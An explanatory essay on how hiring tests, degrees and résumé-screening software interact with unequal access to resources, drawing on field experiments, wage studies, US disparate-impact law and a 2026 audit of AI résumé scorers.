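
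Making résumés anonymous hurt minority applicants. They were 2.4 percentage points less likely than other applicants to get an interview when résumés were ordinary, and 13 points less likely when résumés were anonymous. The gap in hiring grew by 3.7 points. Firms didn't interview fewer people overall, so other applicants gained. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that the chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22 for people of foreign origin or from deprived areas, and rose from one in eight to one in six for everyone else.

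Part of the explanation is that the participating firms, according to J-PAL, had been giving less weight to interrupted work histories and other bad signs when the applicant belonged to a minority. A recruiter who sees an address in a poor neighborhood may attribute a year without a job to the shortage of work there rather than to the applicant, but cannot do so when the address is hidden.

The same thing can happen with Ana's employer. With T spread evenly from 1 to 7 as before, minority scores run from 1 to 7 and majority scores from 3 to 9. An employer who allows for access interviews minority applicants who score at least 4 and majority applicants who score at least 6, which is four of the seven possible scores in each group. An employer who can't see applicants' groups has to use the same cutoff for everyone. A cutoff of 5 keeps the total number of interviews the same, but now only three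 of the seven minority scores qualify, compared with five of the seven majority scores.

Under this bar, Ben gets an interview with his score of 5, and a minority applicant with a 4 loses one. If access raised Ben's score but not his skill, he would perform at 3 on the job and the other applicant at 4, so the employer has interviewed the weaker candidate because applications were anonymous. If access built skill, Ben would perform at 5 and is the stronger candidate. The French trial followed applicants only as far as hiring, so it can't show whether the recruiters' allowances were accurate.

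In the American experiment by Bohren and colleagues, hiring managers gave Black applicants lower ratings for a lack of experience even though they knew that discrimination had caused it. Anonymous applications should help people whose background a recruiter would have held against them. In the French trial, anonymity did reduce recruiters' favoritism toward people like themselves. The Connexion reported that men had tended to recruit men, women to recruit women and young people to recruit the young.

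Behaghel and colleagues also point out that the firms that volunteered had been more likely to interview and hire minority applicants when they could see names than the firms that declined. The trial therefore mostly hid applicants' backgrounds from employers who had been using them in the applicants' favor. The government abandoned the policy in 2015.

### Effects on other applicants

When a trial helps one person get a job, someone else may miss out on it. Suppose two equal groups of job seekers compete for 200 jobs, and only one group has writing software. If that group gets 104 jobs and the other gets 96, the software appears to raise hiring by 8 percent. But giving everyone the software wouldn't raise total hiring, because there would still be only 200 jobs. Wiles and colleagues say their experiment can't measure this displacement. They expect it to be small, because newcomers to the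 platform also compete with many established workers.

Pallais hired enough people to look for effects on the wider market. She compared how employment and pay changed after the experiment across oDesk's 74 job categories, which differed in how many of her workers were likely to apply. She estimates that total employment rose by 950 hours a week, while the people she had hired worked an extra 1,010 hours, so they took only about 60 hours a week from others. But hourly pay fell by an estimated $0.22 on average, so other workers may have lost income even if they kept their jobs. These estimates are less reliable than her main results because they rest on the assumption that the categories would have followed similar trends without the experiment.

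The South African trial gave public certificates to 2,247 people in a city with about two million workers, far too few to affect the whole market. Carranza and colleagues learned more about market-wide effects from a separate experiment, in which they sent four real job seekers' résumés to each of 998 vacancies and attached certificates to either one or three of them. When only one résumé had a certificate, it raised that applicant's chance of an interview by about 1 percentage point, from 8.7 percent, though this result was only marginally significant. When three had certificates, the advantage disappeared, and firms offered about the same total number of interviews as when only one did.

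So part of the benefit may come from having a certificate when others don't. Universal certificates could still help firms choose better among the people they interview, but the experiment didn't measure this. They could also create a new disadvantage for applicants who leave theirs out, because employers might assume they have something to hide.

Making the French policy compulsory for every employer might have had the opposite effect to the trial, because it would have covered the 38 percent of invited firms that refused to take part. Those firms had already been less willing to interview minority applicants.

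## Observational studies of test scores, degrees and job performance

Researchers can randomly assign certificates or first jobs, but not families or schools. To estimate how early access to resources affects later pay, economists therefore compare people whose records already differ, and they have to decide which differences to control for. The best-known dispute over that decision concerns a test that American teenagers took in 1980.

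### One test score and the wage gap

*The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences* (Neal and Johnson, 1996) uses a survey that follows 12,686 Americans born between 1957 and 1964. In 1980 more than 90 percent of them took the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which the US military uses to screen recruits. It covers vocabulary, reading comprehension, arithmetic and mathematics. Neal and Johnson kept only people who were 18 or younger when they took the test. Almost none of them had started college or full-time work, so universities and employers could not have affected their scores directly. The wage data are from 1990 and 1991, when these people were in their late twenties.

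The table shows how much less or more Black workers earned per hour than white workers of the same sex.

| Held equal | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 22% less | 17% less |
| Age and years of schooling | 18% less | 14% less |
| Age and test score | 7% less | 4% more |

The test score accounts for about 70 percent of the gap among men and all of it among women. The 4 percent lead among women could be due to chance. Years of schooling account for far less. Neal and Johnson trust the result for women less because it covers only women with jobs, who may not be typical.

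Leaving out people without jobs also affects the comparison for men, because Black men were more often out of work. When Neal and Johnson added men without jobs to the data and assigned them a very low wage, the median wage for Black men was 30 percent lower than for white men overall and 13 percent lower at equal test scores. They treat the 13 percent figure as an upper limit on the average gap in wage offers at equal scores.

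The result does not show that employers pay for skill unless the test measures skill equally well in both groups. If access to resources raised Ben's score without improving his skill, and employers paid him the same as Ana, a study like this would find no pay gap, although Ana would be doing better work for the same money.

Neal and Johnson answer this concern with a 1991 study by the National Academy of Sciences and the US Department of Defense. The researchers watched people do their jobs instead of relying on supervisors' ratings. They divided the work of a Marine rifleman, for example, into 15 tasks and many yes-or-no subtasks. Across 23 military occupations, the median correlation between test score and performance was 0.38. If the test understated Black recruits' skill, they should have outperformed white recruits with the same scores, but they performed about the same or slightly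 worse. This is good evidence against a large racial difference in how the test measures skill, though the study covers only people who joined the military.

### Where the score gap comes from

The average Black teenager scored about one standard deviation below the average white teenager. The table shows how much of this gap remained, in standard deviations, when Neal and Johnson compared teenagers with similar families and schools.

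| Held equal | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Also parents' education and professional status | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Also number of siblings and reading materials at home | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Also features of the high school, such as its dropout rate | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The last row covers only about half the sample, because many schools did not answer the survey. The part that remains is hard to interpret, since the survey had no information on elementary schools and only rough measures of what parents could provide.

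Schooling also raised AFQT scores. Children born late in the year often start school a year later, so Neal and Johnson could compare teenagers who had completed different amounts of school because of their birthdays. They estimate that an extra year of school raised scores by 0.22 standard deviations for men and 0.25 for women. AFQT scores therefore partly reflect what people have had the chance to learn.

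In the debate about discrimination, people who think employers mostly pay for skill can cite this study's small wage gap at equal scores, and people who think unequal access holds Black workers back can cite its findings on the sources of the score gap. Both claims can be true. The first table may nearly satisfy a defender of formal equality of opportunity, but a follower of Rawls would object to what the second shows.

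### Holding education equal as well

Lang and Manove (2006), in *Education and Labor-Market Discrimination*, found that Black Americans in the survey had about three-quarters of a year less education than white Americans on average, but more education than white Americans of the same sex with the same test score. This difference was about 1.2 years for men and 1.3 years for women, and comparing earnings at equal scores does not show it. If employers reward education, Black workers should earn more than white workers with equal scores, but Black men did not.

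Lang and Manove compared men's wages from 1996 to 2000. These are their results for the age group that Neal and Johnson had studied.

| Held equal | Black men's hourly pay compared with white men's |
|---|---|
| Age | 30% less |
| Age and education | 25% less |
| Age and test score | 10% less |
| Age, test score and education | 15% less |

The difference in education barely changed when Lang and Manove compared students whose schools had similar resources. It also appeared among people who took the test before they had finished their education. Both findings are evidence against the explanation that Black students attended worse schools and so needed more years of education to reach the same score.

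Their own explanation is that employers find it harder to judge how productive Black applicants are, so they rely more on education. In their model, leaving out an adjustment for uncertainty, the logarithm of the wage is

λp + (1 − λ)q,

where p is the employer's own imperfect estimate of the applicant's productivity, q is what the applicant's education suggests, and λ, between 0 and 1, rises with the accuracy of the employer's estimate. Both p and q are in logarithms. Suppose another year of education makes an applicant look 10 percent more productive without changing what the person can do. It raises the wage by about 2 percent if λ is 0.8 and by about 5 percent if λ is 0.5. Applicants whom employers judge less accurately therefore have more reason to stay in school.

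The model predicts that the difference in education is largest at middling ability and disappears at the extremes, where people either gain little from signaling or get enough education for employers to judge them accurately. The data for men fit this well. The difference peaked at about 1.3 years, at a score slightly below average, and vanished at almost two standard deviations below the average and about 1.7 above it. But the model also predicts that Black men earn more than white men with the same score, and they did not. Lang and Manove acknowledge this and say that either discrimination or something missing from the data could explain it.

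### How holding a variable equal changes the question

A small causal graph shows why the gap grew when Lang and Manove added education. The main chain is

group → test score → education → pay,

and three more arrows run from group to education, from group to pay, and from test score to pay. Test score and education are both mediators, so holding either one equal removes some of the ways in which group membership affects pay.

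Suppose each point on a test adds $1,000 to yearly pay and each year of education adds $2,000. Employers pay Black workers $2,000 less a year than white workers with the same score and education. Black workers score 5 points lower on average. This gap alone would reduce their education by two years, but they stay in school one year longer than white workers with the same score.

| Held equal | Routes from group to pay that remain | Gap |
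|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All of them | $9,000 |
| Score | Group → pay, and group → education → pay | $0 |
| Score and education | Group → pay | $2,000 |

The first figure includes everything that made the groups differ, from childhood onward. The second shows how much less Black workers earn because of what happened after the test. The third shows how much less employers pay them for the same score and education. The second figure is zero despite discrimination, because Black workers make up for the $2,000 by spending another year in school. Lang and Manove give such an example, in which the market treats Black workers as if they had one year less education.

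Neal and Johnson did not control for later education because, if discrimination discourages people from studying, comparing only people with equal education hides part of the harm. This argument is reasonable, but Black students stayed in school longer than white students with the same scores, which weakens it.

Adding education to the comparison creates another problem if something unrecorded affects both education and pay. Suppose family encouragement keeps students in school and later helps them at work. Black students stay in school longer than white students with the same score, so a white student who stayed as long as a Black student with that score probably had more encouragement. The white student might then earn more because of that encouragement, but the difference would appear to be due to race. When Lang and Manove also held parents' education and the number of siblings equal,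 the wage gap typically fell by about three percentage points.

### Expectations and early gaps

The graph also leaves out any influence employers might have on test scores. If teenagers study less because they expect discrimination, their scores already reflect discrimination in the labor market. Neal and Johnson checked whether employers rewarded high scores less when the worker was Black, and found no clear difference. But they cite a study of men's earnings in 1964, in which higher scores raised earnings much less for Black men. Parents who remembered that period may have expected little reward for their children's schooling, and Neal and Johnson say they can't rule this out with their data.

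Carneiro, Heckman and Masterov (2003), in *Labor Market Discrimination and Racial Differences in Premarket Factors*, examined when the racial gap in test scores begins. On a test in which children point to parts of the body, gaps appeared at ages one and two, though not always among girls. By ages five and six, the average Black boy ranked almost 18 percentile points below the average white boy in math. By ages 13 and 14, the gap was more than 22 points. Among boys with similar family incomes and home environments, whose mothers had similar education and test scores, the gap was about 8 points at ages five and six and 11 points at ages 13 and 14.

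Five-year-olds have no view of the labor market, so their own expectations can't explain most of this, though their parents' expectations might. Carneiro and colleagues found that Black parents and children expected less schooling than white ones when the children were young, but expectations were much closer by the late teens. Among 17- and 18-year-old boys in school, Black students put their chance of being enrolled the next year at 93.6 percent and white students at 95.7 percent. The shares actually enrolled were 76.4 percent for Black students and 81.9 percent for white students.

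Such answers are hard to interpret. In the same survey, Black teenagers put their chance of dying within a year at 22 percent and white teenagers at 16 percent, both far too high. Low expectations can also be a realistic response to weak schools and have nothing to do with employers.

Neal and Johnson had excluded schooling after the test because expected discrimination might affect it. Carneiro and colleagues call the cutoff at the test date arbitrary, because expected discrimination could also affect earlier schooling, and that schooling raises test scores. They estimated what each person would have scored with only eight years of schooling and used that score instead. In 1990, Black men earned 6 percent less than white men with the same original score, but 12 percent less than white men with the same corrected score.

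They describe the correction as a worst case for Neal and Johnson, because it treats the whole racial difference in schooling before the test as a possible result of expected discrimination. They still conclude that early childhood is the most promising time to act. But skill seems to explain less of the wage gap when it is measured earlier.

### Texas students with equal scores

A study of people born 25 years later found a much larger gap. In *The Distinct Trajectories of Black and White Students with Identical Achievement*, a preliminary draft dated December 2025, Arenberg, Neller and Verma linked Texas school records to college and earnings records for about 85,000 Black and 303,000 white students. They followed students born from 1986 to 1991 up to age 30 but measured earnings at ages 27 and 28, before the pandemic could affect them. They averaged each student's math scores over many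 grades and compared Black and white students in the same percentile.

| | Yearly earnings gap at equal scores | Same comparison within high schools |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | About $10,000 | About $6,000 |
| Men | About $15,000 | About $10,000 |
| Women | About $5,000 | None |

The gap was similar for weak and strong students and made up about 60 percent of the whole racial gap in earnings. At most score levels, Black students were at least as likely as white students with the same scores to start college, but they were less likely to finish. Arenberg and colleagues estimate that this difference in degrees explains less than a tenth of the earnings gap. The gap among men hardly changed when they looked only at men with no criminal conviction or only at men whose birth certificates named a father.

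Part of the contrast with the older study comes from the measure of pay. Neal and Johnson mainly compared the hourly wages of people with jobs, while Arenberg and colleagues compared yearly earnings and counted up to three consecutive quarters without pay as zero. Unemployment accounts for about half of the Texas gap. The different measures probably don't explain the whole contrast, because Black men with jobs also earned less than white men with the same scores.

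Another problem is that test scores contain some luck. Since Black students' average was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a Black student with a high score is somewhat more likely to have scored above their true skill by luck than a white student with the same score. If the scores are 90 percent reliable in both groups, students with equal scores would still differ in true skill by an average of 10 percent of 0.7, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is small, and averaging over many grades should keep it small. The earnings gaps were larger when the researchers used only elementary school tests, which could be because those scores are noisier or because the groups' skills diverged later. Of students in the top fifth in elementary school, 34 percent of the Black students and 60 percent of the white students were still in the top fifth in high school.

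Arenberg and colleagues say their results are consistent with substantial discrimination in the labor market. They consider whether Black students with equal scores had other disadvantages, such as less family wealth, but argue against this because those students missed fewer days of school. Attendance seems a weak test, since a family can get its children to school every day and still have no savings and no contacts among employers. The study shows that equal math scores did not lead to equal earnings, especially for men, but it can't show how much of the difference employers caused.

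The same records show unequal access before anyone applied for a job. Among students scoring around the 95th percentile, about 30 percent of white students but 20 percent of Black students spent at least half of their grades in gifted programs. Among students with the lowest scores, Black students were about a quarter as likely as white students to get extra help through special education.

### Degrees from selective colleges

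Many employers consider which college an applicant attended as well as whether they have a degree. In *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026) linked admissions records to test scores and tax records to study the "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago). Children from the richest 1 percent of families were more than twice as likely to attend one of these colleges as middle-class children with similar scores on the SAT or ACT admissions tests.

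Two-thirds of that difference arose because the colleges admitted rich applicants at higher rates, and the rest because rich students were more likely to apply and to accept an offer. Chetty and colleagues trace the admissions advantage to preferences for the children of alumni, the weight given to nonacademic credentials, and the recruitment of athletes. Deming (2023), summarizing the research in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, reports that alumni children from the richest families were five times as likely to get in as applicants with comparable credentials. Rich applicants had no admissions advantage at leading public universities.

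Chetty and colleagues measured the effect of attending these colleges by comparing applicants on waiting lists. Admission from a waiting list depends partly on factors unrelated to the applicant's prospects, so this comparison is closer to an experiment than a comparison of all graduates would be. Attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average leading public university raised the chance of reaching the top 1 percent of earners by 50 percent, nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school, and almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm.

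The study can't show directly whether these firms hired better-trained people, trusted the college's name or met students through its network. An earlier version, *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023), reports much smaller effects on average earnings than on getting jobs at such firms. If the colleges made all their students much more productive, average earnings would probably rise a good deal too. The results fit better with the colleges giving students access to particular employers and careers, although top jobs may also reward skills that matter little elsewhere.

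Test scores and other academic credentials predicted later success well, but the three factors that favored rich applicants were unrelated or negatively related to later outcomes. An employer who prefers Ivy-Plus graduates is therefore relying partly on academic ability and partly on family advantages that don't help identify good candidates. Looking at academic records directly would partly separate the two, though the records also reflect the schools that applicants could attend.

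### How well selection methods predict performance

Pay and prestigious jobs are indirect evidence of how well people work. Industrial psychologists instead calculate a selection method's *validity*, the correlation between applicants' results on it and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. For decades many relied on a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents lower validity estimates for most methods.

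In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same planned questions, and in a work sample test, applicants do part of the job. The table's fourth column converts the revised validity into the chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants would also do the job better, assuming bell-shaped distributions. The last column shows how many standard deviations lower Black test takers score, on average, than white test takers.

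| Method | 1998 validity | Revised validity | Higher scorer does better | Black-white gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.54 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% | – |

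Years of experience barely predict job performance, which makes requiring them hard to justify, since earlier discrimination can determine who has experience. Validity also varies widely around the average. Sackett and colleagues estimate that structured interviews have a validity below 0.18 in about a tenth of settings.

The revision is mostly about a statistical correction. Firms usually have performance records only for people they hired, and if they hired on test scores, those people's scores are more alike than the applicants' were. This lowers the correlation, so researchers adjust it upward. In the simplest case, where the firm selected people on the test alone, the corrected value is

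rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)),

where r is the correlation among employees and U is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. If r is 0.25 and employees' scores are 90 percent as spread out as applicants' scores, the corrected value is 0.28. If they are only 70 percent as spread out, it is 0.35.

Researchers rarely know this ratio for every study, so they have taken it from the studies that reported it and applied it to the rest. Sackett and colleagues object that the reported ratios come mostly from studies that tested applicants and followed the people hired. About 80 percent of studies instead tested current employees, whom the firm had usually chosen by some other method. These employees' scores should be nearly as spread out as applicants' scores, so applying the large correction to them exaggerates validity. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where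 they had no good estimate of the ratio.

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, reply that range restriction is still a problem when information about the ratio is lacking. They cite evidence that employees' scores on cognitive ability tests are only about 70 percent as spread out as applicants' scores, and older reviews in which the two kinds of study produced similar correlations. They would estimate the spread among applicants from national figures, reduced modestly because applicants for any one job are more alike than the whole workforce. This seems better than assuming no restriction, at least for ability tests, although a national figure may fit a particular job badly.

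Researchers still disagree. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) maintains that the evidence supports continued use of these tests. But newer data also suggest a low figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2024) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports an average validity of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them. Applying the 70 percent ratio to the second figure with the simple formula would raise it to about 0.31. Even with the old estimate of 0.51, test scores would leave about three-quarters of the variation in performance unexplained.

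The size of the correction matters to an employer choosing a hiring method. If cognitive ability tests predict best, an employer may have to accept a large racial gap in scores to get the most accurate predictions. On the revised estimates, structured interviews predict better and have a much smaller gap. If scores follow a bell curve and an employer sets a cutoff that 20 percent of white applicants pass, about 5 percent of Black applicants would pass on an ability test and about 14 percent in a structured interview. Some of these gaps were estimated from current employees, so the figures for applicants could differ.

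Sackett and colleagues note that several of the best methods measure things people can improve with study and practice. That is an advantage over tests of more fixed traits, but only for people who get the chance to practice. Job knowledge and work sample tests also make little sense for jobs that people learn after being hired, and applicants whom no employer has trained will do badly on these tests even if they would learn quickly.

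### Prediction despite unequal access

None of these validity figures shows where applicants' skills came from, or even that a test treats groups alike. In the example of Ana's employer, T is again spread evenly from 1 to 7, and there are equal numbers of majority and minority applicants. The correlation between score and performance is 1 if access built skill, and still 0.89 if access only improved the score, more than twice as high as for any method in the table. A firm could therefore get an excellent result from a validity study even though every majority applicant's score includes two points that don't reflect skill.

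To find that error, the firm would have to compare the two groups' job performance at equal scores, as the military study did. That study found no such error in the AFQT, but teenagers' AFQT scores still rose with their parents' education and with each year of school. A qualification can therefore predict performance equally well for both groups and still reflect unequal access to resources.

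## Audits of résumé-screening software and the legal test for qualifications

Under US law, an employer whose requirement excludes one group more than another may have to show that the requirement is related to the job, but not that everyone had the same chance to meet it. Researchers who audit résumé-screening software have started to use this legal test to decide which differences in scores count as discrimination, so their audits can also miss unequal access to resources.

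### Griggs v. Duke Power

The legal test for qualifications goes back to the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a decision about Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination. Duke Power ran a power station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until Title VII took effect in July 1965, Black employees could work only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department.

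When the company dropped this restriction, it began to require a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. New employees who wanted jobs outside Labor also had to pass two aptitude tests. Two months later, the company let existing employees without a diploma qualify for transfers by passing a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test. The passing scores were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed.

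The Court took its figures on the effects of such requirements from the 1960 census and from another case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men in North Carolina who had finished high school | 34% | 12% |
| People who passed a set of tests that included Duke Power's two | 58% | 6% |

The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to high school. The Supreme Court held that good intentions were not enough. If a requirement excludes Black workers at a higher rate, the employer must show that it is related to job performance, and a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements were related to job performance. A vice president testified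 that the company expected them to improve the workforce in general, but white employees hired before the diploma rule were doing well without diplomas and were promoted at about the same rate as graduates.

Lawyers call the unequal effect of a neutral rule *disparate impact*. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a claim now has three steps.

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
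2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparate impact.

According to the National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026), evidence that the practice predicts who will do the job well, for example, would satisfy step 2.

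### Related to the job but not equally open

The justices traced the gap in test results to the inferior education that Black workers had received in segregated schools. But Duke Power could probably have kept its diploma rule if it had shown that high school graduates ran the plant better, even though white men were almost three times as likely to have a diploma. The Court said that Title VII does not guarantee everyone a job regardless of qualifications. In a footnote, it quoted a memorandum in which two senators managing the bill assured colleagues that employers could keep genuine qualification tests even if some groups did better on them "because of differences in background and education".

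Ana's employer would have a similar defense. With T spread as before, two in seven minority applicants get an offer, compared with four in seven majority applicants. Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is suspiciously low if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Here the minority rate is 50 percent of the majority rate. But if access built skill, the score equals job performance, so the employer can show that the test is related to the job, and Ana would lose her case even though she never had Cara's schooling.

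If access improved the score but not performance, the employer might still get past step 2, because the score would predict performance well. Ana's best argument would then come at step 3. Subtracting two points from the scores of everyone with good access would make the scores predict performance better and give both groups the same chance of an offer. But the employer would need a record of each applicant's access. The 1991 law also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex, which rules out group-based corrections such as Q − 2A.

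Title VII doesn't require employers to select on merit. If an employer chose accountants by their crossword skills and all protected groups did equally well at crosswords, nobody would have a disparate-impact claim.

### Enforcement since 2025

The three steps are still in the statute, and workers can still bring claims under Title VII and state laws, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. However, federal agencies have largely withdrawn from enforcement.

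In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority and to review pending cases. It described the doctrine as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination whenever outcomes differ. That description is hard to reconcile with step 2, which an employer can satisfy with good evidence. The order also called for guidance on giving people without a college education equal access to jobs, an aim that critics of credentialism share.

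The EEOC then stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to the National Law Review, and in June 2026 it adopted a national plan that prioritizes action against intentional discrimination. Five days later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued the opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026). The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that only practices likely to reflect intentional discrimination should create liability. Under this reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.

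The office presumes that ordinary requirements are job-related. Friedman (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*, quotes the office's list, which includes high school graduation, one of the two requirements over which Duke Power lost its case. The company hoped its requirements would generally improve its workforce, and under the new standard that might well have been enough to justify them.

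The office mainly argues that fear of lawsuits pushes employers to make decisions by race, as New Haven did when it discarded its firefighters' exam. This worry has some merit, because an employer who can't afford to study whether its test works may be tempted to equalize hiring rates instead. But an employer can also reduce the risk of a lawsuit by dropping a requirement that nobody has shown to be useful, which helps everyone who fails to meet it. The office would treat even a neutral change as discrimination if the employer made it to alter the racial balance. On that view, Ana's employer could presumably correct scores for access to predict performance better, but not to hire more minority applicants.

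On June 30, the EEOC rescinded two guidance documents that were nearly 40 years old (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026). In October, it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring practices has gone to the White House for review.

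The opinion binds only the EEOC, not the courts, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* warns employers that judges may continue to read *Griggs* as broadly as before. In July 2026 the Education Department also stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Less federal scrutiny of schools could leave in place more of the unequal access to resources that later shows up in job applications.

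The opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep checking their hiring tools for unequal effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Employers who do check need a way to separate the differences they can defend from the rest.

### An audit built on the legal test

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) propose such a method for software that scores résumés. Earlier audits of language models often put different names on the same résumé, so, like audits of human employers, they miss systemic discrimination. Yu and colleagues instead created 60,884 fictitious résumés in which education and experience vary with sex, race and age roughly as they do among American workers.

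| Occupation | Résumés |
|---|---|
| Construction laborers | 5,910 |
| Accountants and auditors | 7,784 |
| Software developers | 13,370 |
| Teachers in elementary and middle schools | 16,188 |
| Registered nurses | 17,632 |

Each applicant's sex, race, age, state and education came from a 2023 census survey of people aged 18 to 44 who had jobs in these occupations. Years of experience came from a model fitted to a long-running household survey, and first names and surnames came from official name records. Fixed rules then turned each profile into a résumé with invented schools and companies. Language models received the résumés as text, and vision models received them as images, with and without a computer-generated photograph. Every model scored each applicant's suitability for the job from 0 to 100.

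The method is a form of path-specific analysis. It treats education and experience as qualifications, and names and addresses as proxies for sex or race. Let M(i, j, k) be the average score of applicants from group i whose qualifications follow the pattern of group j and whose names and addresses follow the pattern of group k, with age and other characteristics held equal. If women are group 0 and men are group 1, the effects are:

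- Total effect: M(1, 1, 1) − M(0, 0, 0)
- Direct effect: M(1, 0, 0) − M(0, 0, 0)
- Qualification effect: ½[M(1, 1, 1) − M(1, 0, 1)] + ½[M(1, 1, 0) − M(1, 0, 0)]
- Proxy effect: ½[M(1, 1, 1) − M(1, 1, 0)] + ½[M(1, 0, 1) − M(1, 0, 0)]

The direct, qualification and proxy effects add up to the total. Qualifications could matter more with one set of names than with another, so the formulas average over both sets. If where people live affects their education, that influence is counted in the proxy effect.

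Yu and colleagues link the qualification effect to business necessity, which an employer may be able to defend in court. They link the proxy effect to *redlining*, the practice of treating people worse because of where they live, and regard it as illegal.

### Five patterns in 120 cases

Yu and colleagues tested four models on every combination of five occupations, three résumé formats and two protected attributes, for a total of 120 cases. They counted an effect as present if its 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. Some cases fit more than one pattern.

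| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé does not state sex or race | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| Qualification effect but no direct or proxy effect | 6 of 120 |
| Proxy effect but no direct or qualification effect | 6 of 120 |
| Both qualification and proxy effects | 53 of 120 |

In GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers, opposing effects almost cancelled out. Men's education and experience raised their average score by 1.63 points relative to women's. Their names and addresses lowered it by 0.78 points, and the estimated direct effect lowered it by another 0.88. The total difference was −0.03 points, which could easily be chance, so an auditor who compared only men's and women's average scores would have missed these effects.

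Partial cancellation was much more common. In 38 of the 53 cases with both a qualification and a proxy effect, the two had opposite signs. In all ten of the 53 cases that concerned sex among software developers, qualifications favored men and proxies favored women.

The counts don't measure how large the effects were. With thousands of résumés, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. InternVL2's scores of construction laborers by race count as a case with both effects, but the qualification effect was 0.006 points and the proxy effect was 0.007, differences that would almost never change who gets an interview. An effect can also go undetected because the estimate is imprecise. Llama 3.1's scores of male and female teachers count as a case with only a qualification effect, of 0.83 points, but the confidence interval for the proxy effect runs from −0.58 to 0.67.

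Adding photographs noticeably increased the size of the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. When InternVL2 scored construction laborers, the direct effect in favor of men rose from 0.14 points without photographs to 7.36 with them.

### Direct effects without a direct path

The 49 direct effects on résumés without photographs are puzzling because the true direct effect should be zero in all 80 cases. The text of each résumé depends only on the person's age, name, state, education and experience. Yu and colleagues think the models inferred sex or race from names or education and then used it, but that would be a proxy effect. For example, if a model infers from a name that the applicant is a woman and lowers her score, the effect passes through the name.

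A likely explanation is that the analysis used coarser categories than the models received. To get stable estimates, Yu and colleagues grouped first names by typical sex and age, states into four regions, and seven levels of education into three. One of those three levels combines associate's and bachelor's degrees. Suppose a screener gives five more points for a bachelor's degree than for an associate's degree, and that 80 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women at this level have a bachelor's. The analysis would find a direct effect of one point in favor of men, even though the screener responded only to degrees.

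The estimates also rely on comparisons for which there is little data. Estimating M(1, 0, 0) requires men with typically female names, who are rare. Yu and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested the method on models with a known bias, which would show how well it separates the paths. Until someone does, the 49 cases are weak evidence of direct discrimination. The direct effects with photographs are easier to believe, because a photograph gives the model information about sex and race that is in neither the qualifications nor the proxies.

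### Education on the permitted path

Yu and colleagues place education and experience on the permitted path, treating both as what Kilbertus and colleagues call resolving variables. The data do not determine this grouping. Yu and colleagues call it one plausible choice and say that whether a path is fair is a normative question.

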